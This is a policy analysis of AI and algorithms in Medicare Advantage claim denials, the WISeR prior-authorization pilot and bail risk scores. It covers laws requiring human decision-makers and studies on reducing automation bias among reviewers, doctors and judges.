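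KFF suggests that overturn rates may also be high because insurers reverse their own denials to protect their plans' star ratings, which are public quality scores. If an insurer upholds its denial on appeal, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there hurts the plan's rating. In training slides quoted by the Senate subcommittee, Humana told staff that the rating depended on how often the outside reviewer overturned the company's decisions. This somewhat weakens the evidence that the denials were wrong, but an insurer that was confident in its denials would have less to fear from the outside reviewer.

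Healthcare Dive overstates UnitedHealth's role when it attributes the high overall reversal rate largely to that company. UnitedHealth handled 42% of the appeals. If it reversed the denial in 99.7% of them and the overall rate was 95%, the other insurers must have done so in about 92% of theirs.

The inspector general also found that naviHealth, which processed half of all the requests, denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers' own reviewers and 9% for other contractors. Insurers overturned 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. Its higher denial rate could reflect stricter reviewing or harder cases, and the published comparison doesn't separate the two. Insurers and contractors denied 40% of nursing-home residents' requests for skilled care, compared with 11% of everyone else's. Perhaps reviewers assumed that residents could return to their usual beds, but the inspector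 general has asked the Medicare agency to find out why.

### Why software can't be the whole explanation

Insurers denied requests for more expensive kinds of care far more often. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* covers long-term hospitals and inpatient rehabilitation facilities, which give intensive therapy after events such as strokes. The table applies the published percentages to 1,000 requests of each kind.

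| | Long-term hospital | Inpatient rehabilitation | Skilled nursing facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denied | 650 | 540 | 120 |
| Appealed | 234 | 167 | 22 |
| Reversed | 84 | 72 | 20–21 |
| **Overturn rate** | **36%** | **43%** | **95%** |
| Known reversals as a share of denials | 13% | 13% | 17% |
| Denied and never appealed | 416 | 373 | 98 |

For every 1,000 requests, insurers reversed about four times as many denials for long-term hospitals as for nursing facilities, and left about four times as many unexamined. Nursing-facility reviews still look by far the worst when judged by overturn rates alone.

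This pattern is hard to attribute to nH Predict. UnitedHealth says staff stopped using the tool in admission reviews in May 2023. If so, it played no part in the company's denials in June 2024. The company still denied 12.9% of nursing-facility requests that month, about the same as the 12.6% in 2022.

Other insurers' figures support this. According to MedCity News (2026), CVS denied 80% of requests for long-term hospitals, Humana 72% and UnitedHealth 71%, while the rest denied 42%. For inpatient rehabilitation, UnitedHealth denied 66% and the smaller insurers 41%. Denial rates of around 40% across insurers with different systems suggest that much of the cause is how the industry treats this care. Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reports higher rates for naviHealth than for insurers' own reviewers, so the choice of contractor may matter too.

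Money is an obvious possible explanation for the denials. According to KFF, traditional Medicare pays an average of $43,000 for a stay in a long-term hospital, $24,000 for inpatient rehabilitation and $16,000 for a skilled nursing facility, and denial rates follow the same order. The inspector general also found differences between for-profit and nonprofit plans that suggested financial incentives played a role. But a patient who doesn't need a long-term hospital may do well in a cheaper nursing facility. AHIP argues that it makes sense to check requests for post-acute care because its cost and quality vary widely. Its ally the Better Medicare Alliance adds that the data are from 2024 and that insurers have since dropped prior authorization for many services.

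The inspector general's investigators acknowledge that they can't tell from their data which denials were inappropriate. The data also don't record which decisions involved software, so they can't establish whether algorithms were to blame. They do show that insurers later reversed many of the past decisions they might use to train a new model.

### Medicare tries it

Traditional Medicare has rarely required prior authorization, but it is now testing the practice with AI. Its pilot program, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and will run for six years. It covers 13 kinds of service, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, chose services that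 it considers prone to fraud or overuse. It has some grounds for concern, as CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* reports that Medicare's spending on skin substitutes rose by nearly 700% in two years.

According to CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), a technology company handles the requests in each state. A doctor may ask for approval in advance or treat the patient first, in which case the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays. The company must have a clinician review a request before refusing it on medical grounds. It can also refuse a request because of technical errors or missing information. A doctor can resubmit a refused request as often as she likes and can ask to speak to a clinician with relevant expertise.

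For each refusal that stands, CMS pays the vendor 25% of what Medicare typically spends on that service in the area, before adjustments. (The law firm article on Mondaq gives the figure as up to 20%, citing a lawsuit, but the guide is the better authority.) If a treatment usually costs Medicare $1,000, the vendor could earn $250 by refusing it and nothing by approving it. The vendor loses the $250 if the doctor resubmits successfully within 120 days or wins an appeal. But if the doctor gives up, the vendor earns as much from a wrong refusal as from a correct one.

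CMS also adjusts payments for quality, including timeliness and accuracy. But the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, says records it sued to obtain show that low scores reduce payments by only 5–10%. That would leave the vendor with at least $225 of the $250. A Medicare Advantage insurer has an even larger stake in each denial because it keeps all the money the care would have cost. WISeR introduces a smaller version of that incentive into a program that had mostly operated without it.

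The latest official approval figures run to March 30, 2026. In the first three months, two vendors together refused more than 20,000 requests, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that one contractor in Washington, apparently the same company, had approved 47%. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* gives an approval rate in Texas of about 62% on first submission and 84% after physician review. At those rates, 380 of every 1,000 requests fail at first, and 220 of those 380 (58%) are later approved.

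HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* contrasts the 62% with a claim by the Texas vendor, Cohere Health, that its technology only automates approvals and never denies care. The two are compatible. Physicians eventually approved 220 of the 380 doubtful requests, but the published percentages don't show whether those 220 patients were refused first. If the software passed the doubtful requests to physicians, who approved the 220 before anyone received a refusal, human review worked as intended. If the 220 patients were refused first and their doctors had to resubmit, most of the system's refusals were reversed on a second try.

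Traditional Medicare's earlier, limited prior authorization programs are a fairer comparison for WISeR than Medicare Advantage, which EFF uses in its lawsuit to judge Texas. Medicare Advantage insurers approve about 92% of requests, but they also review a great deal of routine care, while WISeR reviews only services that CMS already suspects. The earlier programs denied 28.8% of requests in 2023. Texas's final refusal rate of 16% is below that, and the Washington contractor's 53% is far above it.

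CMS expects an answer within three days, or two in urgent cases. It told members of Congress that early data showed turnaround times of one to about three days. In a letter, the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026) objected that these times seem to cover only the vendor's decision. Doctors also need a tracking number before they can bill, and Medicare's systems can take 24 to 36 hours to create one, according to the guide. In EFF's records, many answers took longer than three days, and one request went unanswered for 83 days. According to RISE's *Another report finds WISeR pilot causing longer delays, higher costs*, the University of Washington's medical system reported average waits of 15 to 20 days, and procedures that once took about two weeks to arrange in the state now often take four to eight weeks. These figures come from hospitals, which dislike the program, but the gap is too large to be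 explained by when each side starts counting.

A rushed launch accounts for some of this. About a month beforehand, Ohio's vendor, Innovaccer, warned CMS that its software was incomplete and not fully tested, and said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. Automatically refusing every request would have been unacceptable. Even so, Ohio doctors complained in March of waiting weeks for answers, and automatic approval can't help if a request doesn't get through.

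Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared use of the targeted services in the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports their finding that steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other targeted services by 19.5%. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* adds that services outside the program did not change significantly, so the program is the likely cause. Neprash says they can't yet tell whether the lost care was wasteful or necessary.

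Some patients may have given up that care without being refused it. CBS News describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who gets regular injections for back pain and lives two and a half hours from his clinic. After the program began, he made one trip and learned that he needed approval, then made another for the injection. When the clinic asked him to come in again to fill out a form, he didn't go, so a denial rate would not count him.

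WISeR is therefore poor evidence about AI, because it combined a new approval requirement, unfinished software and vendors paid for refusals. EFF also notes that little is known about the AI systems themselves. Prior authorization reduces spending even without AI. In its Federal Register (2025) notice for the program, CMS cited earlier efforts that had significantly cut what it paid for targeted services. To learn what the software adds, CMS would have to compare these vendors with ordinary reviewers applying the same rules under the same payment terms.

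CMS plans to let providers who submit at least ten requests and have 90% of them approved become exempt from review for a year or more. This avoids some unnecessary checks without using software to judge individual patients, but vendors are more likely to refuse the requests they still review.

### Learning from past denials

Many models learn what to approve from an insurer's earlier decisions. If some of those decisions were wrong, the model will learn the mistakes too. Mello and colleagues warn that such a system treats past denials as accurate signals of what care was appropriate.

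Suppose reviewers denied 100 of 1,000 past requests and 50 of those denials were wrong. Ten patients appealed successfully, and the insurer corrected their records. The training data then contain 90 denials, of which 40 are wrong. A model that reproduces the data perfectly will deny 90 of the next 1,000 similar requests, including 40 that it should approve. Yet if the insurer tests the model against the corrected records, it will score 100%, because those records contain the same 40 errors.

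CVS's test had this flaw. The company trained its model on requests from 2017 and most of 2018, and staff then compared the model's answers on later requests with the judgments of the company's reviewers. If a reviewer wanted to deny care that a patient needed and the model approved it, the test counted the approval as a mistake.

The damage depends on how the insurer uses the model's output. If the model can only approve claims, the 40 patients' claims go to a reviewer, who may notice that the patients need the care. If the model recommends denial, the reviewer sees her predecessors' error presented as a prediction and may repeat it. Her decision then becomes training data for the next version. Mello and colleagues describe a similar loop in tools that learn from which outputs their users accept. They add that models can become outdated when coverage rules change, because they learned from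 decisions made under the old rules.

Tools that predict whether an appeal will succeed create a further problem, because they base their predictions on the insurer's past rulings. If an insurer has rejected most appeals, the tool will predict that new ones are very unlikely to succeed, and a hospital that relies on it will stop filing them.

If an insurer trains and tests a model on its own past decisions, the model's accuracy measures only how often it agrees with the insurer. The insurer could get an outside standard by using independent physicians' judgments instead, but that is expensive, and physicians disagree with one another.

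### When hospitals automate too

Hospitals and doctors are adopting the same technology. Their tools can prepare requests, identify which denials an appeal is likely to overturn, and draft the appeal letters. This should help patients whose requests now fail because a document is missing, and if AHIP is right, there are many of them. HEALTH CARE un-covered also describes patent filings by UnitedHealth subsidiaries for software that could write requests, decide them, appeal the denials and review the appeals, though a patent filing doesn't show that a company uses the technology or intends to.

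If hospitals used software to appeal every nursing-facility denial, overturn rates would be more informative because they would no longer be distorted by which denials get appealed. The public would learn how many denials hold up on review. But insurers would face more than five times as many appeals as they do now, when 18% of denials are appealed, and would be tempted to automate those decisions as well. An appeal decided by the model behind the original denial would provide little independent review, because the model would tend to repeat its own errors.

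Making prior authorization requests easier to submit would have less predictable effects. Prior authorization reduces the use of care partly because the requests are a nuisance, so doctors may not bother with doubtful cases. If software can submit a request in seconds, insurers will probably receive more requests for doubtful cases and may respond by denying more or demanding more evidence. Hospitals would then use their software to produce that evidence.

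Both programs would also use the same rules. The hospital's software would search the chart of the woman with the broken hip for phrases that satisfy the insurer's criteria, and the insurer's software would check for those phrases. If the criteria don't mention stairs, neither program is likely to flag them. Faster software on both sides might get her an answer the same afternoon, but a doctor or therapist who knows about the stairs would still have to note them in her chart.

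## Does requiring a human decision-maker protect people?

Most American rules on algorithms in insurance claims and bail leave the final decision to a person. Few specify what that person must read, and hardly any set a standard for how many of the algorithm's errors they should catch. Such rules can make someone accountable for wrong decisions without reducing how often they happen.

### What insurers have to do

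The woman with the broken hip has a Medicare Advantage plan, so federal rules govern her case. Under the 2023 rule, her insurer must consider her medical history and her doctor's recommendations, and have a professional review any denial made on medical grounds. Under CMS guidance from February 2024, which covers a situation almost exactly like hers, an insurer may use software to predict how long a patient will need care after a hospital stay, but it may not end her coverage based on that prediction alone and must first reassess her condition.

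So her insurer can't stop paying on day 16 just because the software predicted 16 days. But the process UnitedHealth describes would seem to satisfy the guidance, because a physician reassesses her, even though the software's prediction helps determine the day.

CMS has since declined to adopt further AI rules for 2026, according to RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026). KFF reports that the Trump administration did not finalize a proposal on bias in Medicare Advantage plans' use of AI.

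States have been more active, though their laws are hard to count. KFF found nine states with laws on AI in coverage decisions in late April 2026, and *States are circling common regulatory approaches for AI in prior authorization* (Digital Health Insights, 2026) lists them. A later list from RISE Health has 13 states, plus Indiana for a law on billing, and Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026) adds Minnesota, for a total of 15. The laws in Colorado, Georgia and Utah don't take effect until January 1, 2027, so 12 states have a law in force in early December 2026.

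Some states required a physician or other clinician to make denials before these laws existed. Holland & Knight's *State AI Health Tracker* (2026) lists examples such as Arkansas, Kentucky and Michigan, whose statutes on this don't mention AI. Such requirements are presumably why Cigna had doctors sign its PxDx denials.

The newer laws go further, but in different ways. Illinois allows an accredited automated process to approve care, but only a "clinical peer" may deny it as medically unnecessary. California requires a qualified professional to review decisions about medical necessity and requires insurers to periodically assess and revise their tools. Texas bars automated systems from making a denial "wholly or partly" and lets its insurance commissioner inspect a company's system at any time.

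Maryland requires insurers to consider each patient's circumstances and to audit their tools every quarter. Since June 2026, insurers have also had to report how many denials they issue and whether software played a part (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026, *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare*). The commissioner can investigate a sharp rise in denials. This is one of the few provisions that concern results rather than procedure, but the reports depend on what insurers count as using software. An insurer whose program approves the easy requests and sends the rest to human reviewers might report that AI played no part in any denial, even though the program determined which patients could be denied.

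### Patients whom state laws don't reach

State insurance laws generally don't apply to Medicare Advantage, and they also don't protect many people insured through their jobs. If the woman were 60 and covered by a policy her employer had bought from an insurer, her state's law would protect her. But most workers with employer coverage are in *self-funded* plans, in which the employer pays the claims and hires an insurer only to administer the plan. A federal law, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), exempts these plans from most state insurance rules, and KFF expects it to override state AI laws on claims review as well. The law could therefore require a human review for one patient but not for another, even when the same reviewer handles both claims with the same software.

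ERISA guarantees a "full and fair" review of claims, but KFF notes that no federal guidance explains what this means when an insurer uses AI. Under the Labor Department's older rules on appeals, the reviewer can't be the person who made the first decision or that person's subordinate, and must give the first decision no deference. If the dispute depends on medical judgment, the reviewer must consult a qualified health professional. These rules are sensible, but they help only patients who appeal. They also cover only one person's deference to another, so they don't address what happens if both reviewers look at the same machine-written summary.

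KFF reports that many insurers pledged in 2025 to have medical professionals review prior authorization denials that involve clinical issues. The pledge may cover some people whom state laws do not, but it is voluntary.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress had not overridden any of these state laws by early December 2026. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a single national standard. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override some state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these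 actions is a statute.

Colorado shows how this pressure can work without a court ruling. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the state's broad AI law, and the Justice Department intervened on its side. Colorado then replaced the law with a much narrower one. Manatt Health reports that the new version largely exempts health insurers and other organizations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. Yet in the same year, Colorado passed a separate law that requires a qualified professional to review medical denials.

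The leading bill in the House, the FRONTIER Act, would probably not affect claims review either. It applies only to companies that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), and it preserves state rules for businesses that use AI. Rep. Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, is rewriting it so that it would not override stricter state laws. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), so her version may have better prospects than the White House's. The nation's governors have also asked Congress to let states keep regulating the use of AI in areas they already oversee, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*.

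### Advice that judges may ignore

Bail laws usually make the risk score advisory. New Jersey's reform law, in force since 2017, requires judges to consider the risk assessment when they set release conditions, and a judge who departs from its recommendation must explain why. Kentucky's 2011 law also required a reason. Neither law requires a judge to explain why she followed the recommendation, so only disagreeing creates extra work. Legislators may have wanted that, since both states were trying to reduce the use of money bail. But the same provision can discourage a judge from rejecting a strict recommendation.

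The best-known American ruling on risk scores, *State v. Loomis* (2016), concerns sentencing rather than bail. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The COMPAS tool rated him high risk, and the trial judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison. COMPAS's maker treated its formula as a trade secret. Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to due process because he could not test its accuracy and because it described a group of people rather than him.

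The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, partly because the trial judge had other reasons for it. It ruled that judges may consider a COMPAS score but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They must also explain what other factors independently support the sentence. Any report that contains a score must warn the judge that

- the company keeps the formula secret
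- nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population
- some studies had questioned whether it rates too many minority offenders as high risk
- such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.

The limits on using the score are hard to apply. The court allowed judges to use it to divert low-risk offenders from prison. If a judge sends one man to prison and diverts another with a similar record because the second man's score is lower, the judge has in effect used the score to decide who goes to prison.

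The warnings have a different weakness. They tell a judge that the tool may be wrong, but they don't help her see when it is. Skitka's students also knew that their aid could fail, and they still followed most of its wrong instructions. A secret formula makes this worse, because a judge who doubts a score can't check how the tool calculated it. A published scoring system, like that of the Public Safety Assessment, probably helps her more than a warning.

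### A different test in Europe

Under European law, whether a decision counts as automated depends on how much the machine's output matters, as well as on whether a person takes part. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it significantly affects them. SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, argued that it made no such decisions because it only calculated scores and banks decided whether to lend.

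The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument in December 2023. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The EU court was also worried that treating only the bank as making a decision would leave a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score and the bank would be unable to explain it.

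This closes an obvious loophole, but "almost all cases" measures agreement rather than deference. A court might conclude that the hypothetical reviewer drew strongly on her tool because she agreed with it in 90 of 100 cases, although she would have given the same answer without it in 85 of them. The court might also conclude that Kentucky's judges did not draw strongly on the recommendation because they often overrode it, although it changed about 15 of every 100 decisions. To apply the test well, a court would need to know what people decide without the score.

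Where an exception in Article 22 allows an automated decision because a contract requires it or the person has consented, that person can still demand human intervention and contest the result. This saves reviewers from checking every case, but it protects only people who ask. In the United States, patients appealed 18% of the nursing-facility denials that the inspector general studied.

The EU's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of this tendency, interpret the output correctly, and override it or stop the system. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires proof that the overseers catch errors.

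These duties are not yet in force. A July 2026 amendment to the Act postponed them to December 2, 2027, for uses on the Act's high-risk list, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products.

The health insurance entry on the Act's high-risk list covers assessing risk and setting prices, but apparently not deciding whether to pay for a nursing-home stay. Another entry covers public authorities that decide who is eligible for health services, so a government program might owe its patients a safeguard that a private insurer doesn't. A pretrial risk tool would probably count as high-risk, because the list includes systems that help judges apply the law to the facts of a case. But the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so a court using a fixed table of points could argue that the Act doesn't cover its tool, even though a statistical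 model produced the points.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. He reviewed 41 policies that restrict fully automated decisions, insist on human discretion or ask for "meaningful" human involvement. The evidence suggests that people can't reliably catch an algorithm's errors and biases. He argues that a policy that assumes they can gives officials a false sense of security, so they adopt tools they would otherwise have rejected. It also lets a tool's vendor and the agency that bought it blame the person overseeing it when it fails.

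The first step is true in many settings, but not all. The child abuse screeners in Allegheny County noticed some of their tool's wrong scores, and a minority of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied did better than the tool they were overriding. A fairer conclusion is that people often can't provide this protection under the working conditions institutions impose on them. Nobody knows whether this is true of insurance reviewers.

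*Loomis* illustrates the second step. The court accepted a score whose formula neither the defendant nor the judge could examine, in large part because the judge remained free to disregard it. CMS offers a similar assurance about WISeR, its pilot of prior authorization in traditional Medicare. According to Mondaq, CMS promises on its website that licensed clinicians make every recommendation not to pay. That promise doesn't address whether the software is accurate or whether paying vendors for refusals affects the clinicians' judgment.

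Whether an oversight rule does harm depends on what would happen without it. If a court would otherwise have rejected a secret score, the judge's discretion allowed the use of a poor tool. But if an insurer would otherwise let software deny claims with no human involved, even a weak review rule removes the worst option. Green writes about government algorithms, and his objection carries more weight for courts, which can go back to deciding without a score, than for insurers, which were automating claims long before legislators considered the issue.

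### What a named person adds

Even if Green is right about catching errors, there may be other reasons to make a named person responsible for each decision. That person can be held liable, has to give reasons, and gives the patient or defendant someone to argue with, though these benefits are uneven.

Liability is the weakest argument for requiring a human decision-maker. Judges are immune from damages for their rulings. Under ERISA, a patient who wins in court generally recovers the benefit she was owed, but not compensation for the harm of going without care. The Lokken lawsuit gives the argument some support, since the plaintiffs would have had much less to enforce if UnitedHealth had not promised human decisions in its plan documents.

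Naming a person as the decision-maker can also shift blame away from the company that built the tool. California legislators tried to prevent this with AB 2575, a bill that would have stopped AI developers and the organizations using their tools from avoiding liability by arguing that a clinician should have overridden the output. *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (Holland & Knight, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill but praised its aims. At the same time, he signed a law requiring clinicians to keep their independent judgment when AI informs care. Because of the veto, companies can still argue that a clinician failed in that duty. Both bills concerned patient treatment, but the vendor of a claims tool could make the same argument about a claims reviewer.

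A duty to give reasons protects people more than a human decision-maker alone, because people can dispute a stated reason. Iowa requires a denial to come with a written explanation that names the criteria behind it. If the insurer's letter states that a patient can walk 200 feet, her family can send the page of her chart that shows she can't. But software could write that letter just as easily, and a written reason doesn't prove that anyone checked the case. The duty can also demand very little, since Kentucky's judges could satisfy theirs with a few words.

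Patients can appeal a decision whether a person or a machine made it. But when the reviewer is a person, a hospital doctor can also phone her and mention that the patient has two flights of stairs at home, and she can change her mind that afternoon.

Human review also makes denials more expensive. Suppose a doctor's time costs an insurer $150 an hour. If she spends five minutes on each claim, each denial costs $12.50, which is more than the insurer would save by denying a $10 laboratory test. If she spends 1.2 seconds, it costs 5 cents. A rule that forces her to read the file would therefore end many small denials even if she never disagreed with the software, but it would do almost nothing to prevent the denial of a nursing-home stay that costs thousands of dollars.

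### What "not the sole basis" forbids

Suppose a physician signs 50 recommended denials in a minute. Her insurer can truthfully say that a doctor made every decision. State laws on this look similar, but whether the insurer has broken one depends on its exact wording. Arizona requires medical directors to "individually review" denials and exercise independent medical judgment, according to Mondaq. Washington requires reviewers to evaluate each patient's history and circumstances, according to PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions*. Indiana requires a professional to review the medical record before an insurer *downcodes* a claim, which means paying for a cheaper service than the one billed. The answers below are plain readings of the wording, not court rulings.

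| What the rule requires | Does signing in seconds break it? |
|---|---|
| A physician makes the denial (Arkansas, Michigan) | Probably not, if signing counts as making it |
| AI is not the sole basis (Iowa, Nebraska) | Yes, if she read only the recommendation, but one more fact might be enough to comply |
| The reviewer uses independent medical judgment (Arizona, Utah) | Probably, though the insurer could argue that easy cases take only seconds |
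| The reviewer considers the patient's record or history (Indiana, Washington) | Yes, if she never opened the file |
| Software does not make the denial, even partly (Texas) | It depends on whether recommending a denial is part of making it |
| A score is itself the decision if people rely on it heavily (*SCHUFA*) | Signing time matters less than how far the score determines the result |

A ban on using an algorithm's recommendation as the "sole basis" for a denial is weaker than it sounds. A physician who reads only the recommendation has one basis for her decision, even though she makes it herself. But if she also glances at the patient's age, the insurer can argue that she had two. The ban rules out denials with no human involved, and perhaps those a physician signs without reading, but it still allows a denial after a hurried look at a summary the software wrote.

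The effect of the Texas law depends on what "partly" means. If it covers every recommendation or summary that influences a reviewer, the law forbids much of what insurers now do. If it covers only software that issues the denial itself, the law adds little to the older ones.

The Indiana and Washington rules are easier to test because they concern something the reviewer must do. An insurer's computer system can usually record whether she opened the file and for how long. That record would expose a physician who signed 50 denials in a minute, though it wouldn't show whether a reviewer understood the file. Patients rarely have access to such records, so enforcing these rules depends on regulators requesting them or courts ordering insurers to produce them. Mondaq notes that plaintiffs in several class actions are now asking courts how much human involvement is enough.

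A signature alone does not correct errors. If 100 of 1,000 recommended denials are wrong, as in the earlier example, a physician who signs them all leaves 100 patients wrongly denied and adds to the cost. Having a doctor's name on the letter might help the few of them who appeal.

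## How can human review be made to catch the machine's errors?

The most promising remedy is to have people reach their own answer first, then show them the machine's answer when the two disagree. Radiologists in Germany have used this method in their everyday work. Researchers have tested most of the other remedies on doctors reading written cases, and apparently none on insurance reviewers.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

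A reviewer who commits to an answer before she sees the machine's can't be anchored by it, and she can then recheck the cases where the two disagree. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) studied a version of this with 119 radiologists at 12 German sites in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. A radiologist using the AI viewer read the mammogram first. If she found nothing suspicious but the software rated the images highly suspicious, an alert marked the region and prompted her to reconsider.

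Radiologists saw this alert 2,233 times and accepted it 1,077 times (48%), which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They spent a median of 99 seconds on examinations in the alert group, compared with 30 seconds on those the software had left unclassified. That difference adds up to roughly 40 extra hours across all the alerts, which is little time for finding 204 cancers, even if a second radiologist would have found some of them anyway. Screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled no more women for further tests. But the radiologists chose when to use the AI viewer, so the two groups of women may have differed, and some of the researchers work for the company that makes it.

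The same software tagged more than half of the mammograms "normal" before anyone read them, and radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on these. Radiologists using the viewer found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged examinations (13 per 100,000). Radiologists working without AI found 25 among 107,164 examinations that the software had rated normal without showing them the rating (23 per 100,000). The tag may have led radiologists to miss some cancers, although the numbers are small and the groups weren't randomized.

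A randomized trial found no advantage in having doctors answer before they saw an AI's analysis. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 US doctors written cases and an AI system that compared its analysis with theirs. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Without AI, doctors scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher.

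However, the AI alone scored as well as the doctors who used it, and the researchers did not plant any wrong advice. The trial therefore provides little evidence on whether deciding first protects people from a machine's errors. Deciding first does seem to take little extra time, since it added about a minute to a ten-minute case. The trial is also somewhat reassuring about algorithm aversion, because doctors who had already committed to an answer still used the advice. Their scores on diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

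When doctors in the trial answered first, the AI had access to their answers, and in 48% of a sample of these cases its supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses. When the AI answered first, that happened in 3%. An insurer that adopts this design should withhold the reviewer's answer from the software until the software has produced its own.

### Prompts and warnings

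A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that interrupts someone who is about to accept advice, such as a box asking why the advice might be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which this question reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did. But people often found the most effective prompts frustrating or cumbersome, so staff in a busy office may want to remove them.

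Unlike Kentucky's 2011 law, a prompt meant to catch the machine's errors should ask people for reasons when they agree with the machine, at least in a sample of cases. Disagreeing should also be easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI and were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra effort. An insurance reviewer will probably reverse fewer denials if she has to fill in a form to reverse one but can accept one with a single click.

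A warning can also show people which advice to doubt. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. The researchers had deliberately put errors in the advice for three of the cases. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test, along with an accuracy rating and a red, yellow or green light for each case. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

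The ratings came from three other language models, so the doctors were partly relying on a second opinion from machines. A second opinion helps only if the other models make different mistakes. Three models trained on the same insurer's past denials might all rate a wrong denial as correct.

### Hiding doubtful advice

A system could instead withhold the advice it is unsure about. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 259 hospital clinicians, using written cases of patients with severe breathing problems. An AI estimated how likely each of three causes was, and the clinicians chose treatments. For some clinicians, the system replaced its wrong estimates with the message "the model defers to you." The table covers the decisions for which the AI's estimate was wrong, plus a few for which the system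 withheld a correct estimate.

| What the clinician saw | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI at all | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's estimate | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the AI deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the wrong estimates prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. Clinicians may have taken a missing estimate as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had all confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision aid at work and by 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small to compare these groups reliably.

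The result matters for insurers that send doubtful requests to human reviewers, who might take "no recommendation" to mean that the software found nothing to support the request, and lean towards denial. Real software would also do worse than this system, because the researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to choose which estimates to hide.

### Explanations for judges

Explanations have a disappointing record and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. One kind, the *counterfactual explanation*, seems well suited to a points-based tool. It gives a small change in the facts that would have changed the machine's output. For the 22-year-old in the bail example, the explanation might be that the tool would recommend a less restrictive release if he were 23. The judge could then see that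 the defendant's age had tipped the recommendation and decide how much weight his age deserves.

Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022), in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, tested counterfactual explanations, which show how changing a defendant's details would change the algorithm's assessment. Eight sitting judges who already used the Public Safety Assessment thought aloud while deciding an average of 4.4 hypothetical cases each. At first, they took the changes as new facts about the defendant. One saw a version with one missed hearing instead of two and thought the record had changed. When the researchers explained that the changes were hypothetical, the judges ignored them because they had to decide about the actual defendant.

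After the first four judges responded this way, the researchers gave the other four a live presentation on what the explanations meant and how to use them. Nearly all of these judges could then explain the idea correctly, but they still didn't use it. Yacoby and colleagues suggest legal training is the reason. Judges often ask what would have happened if someone had acted differently, but not what a tool would have recommended for someone with a different record.

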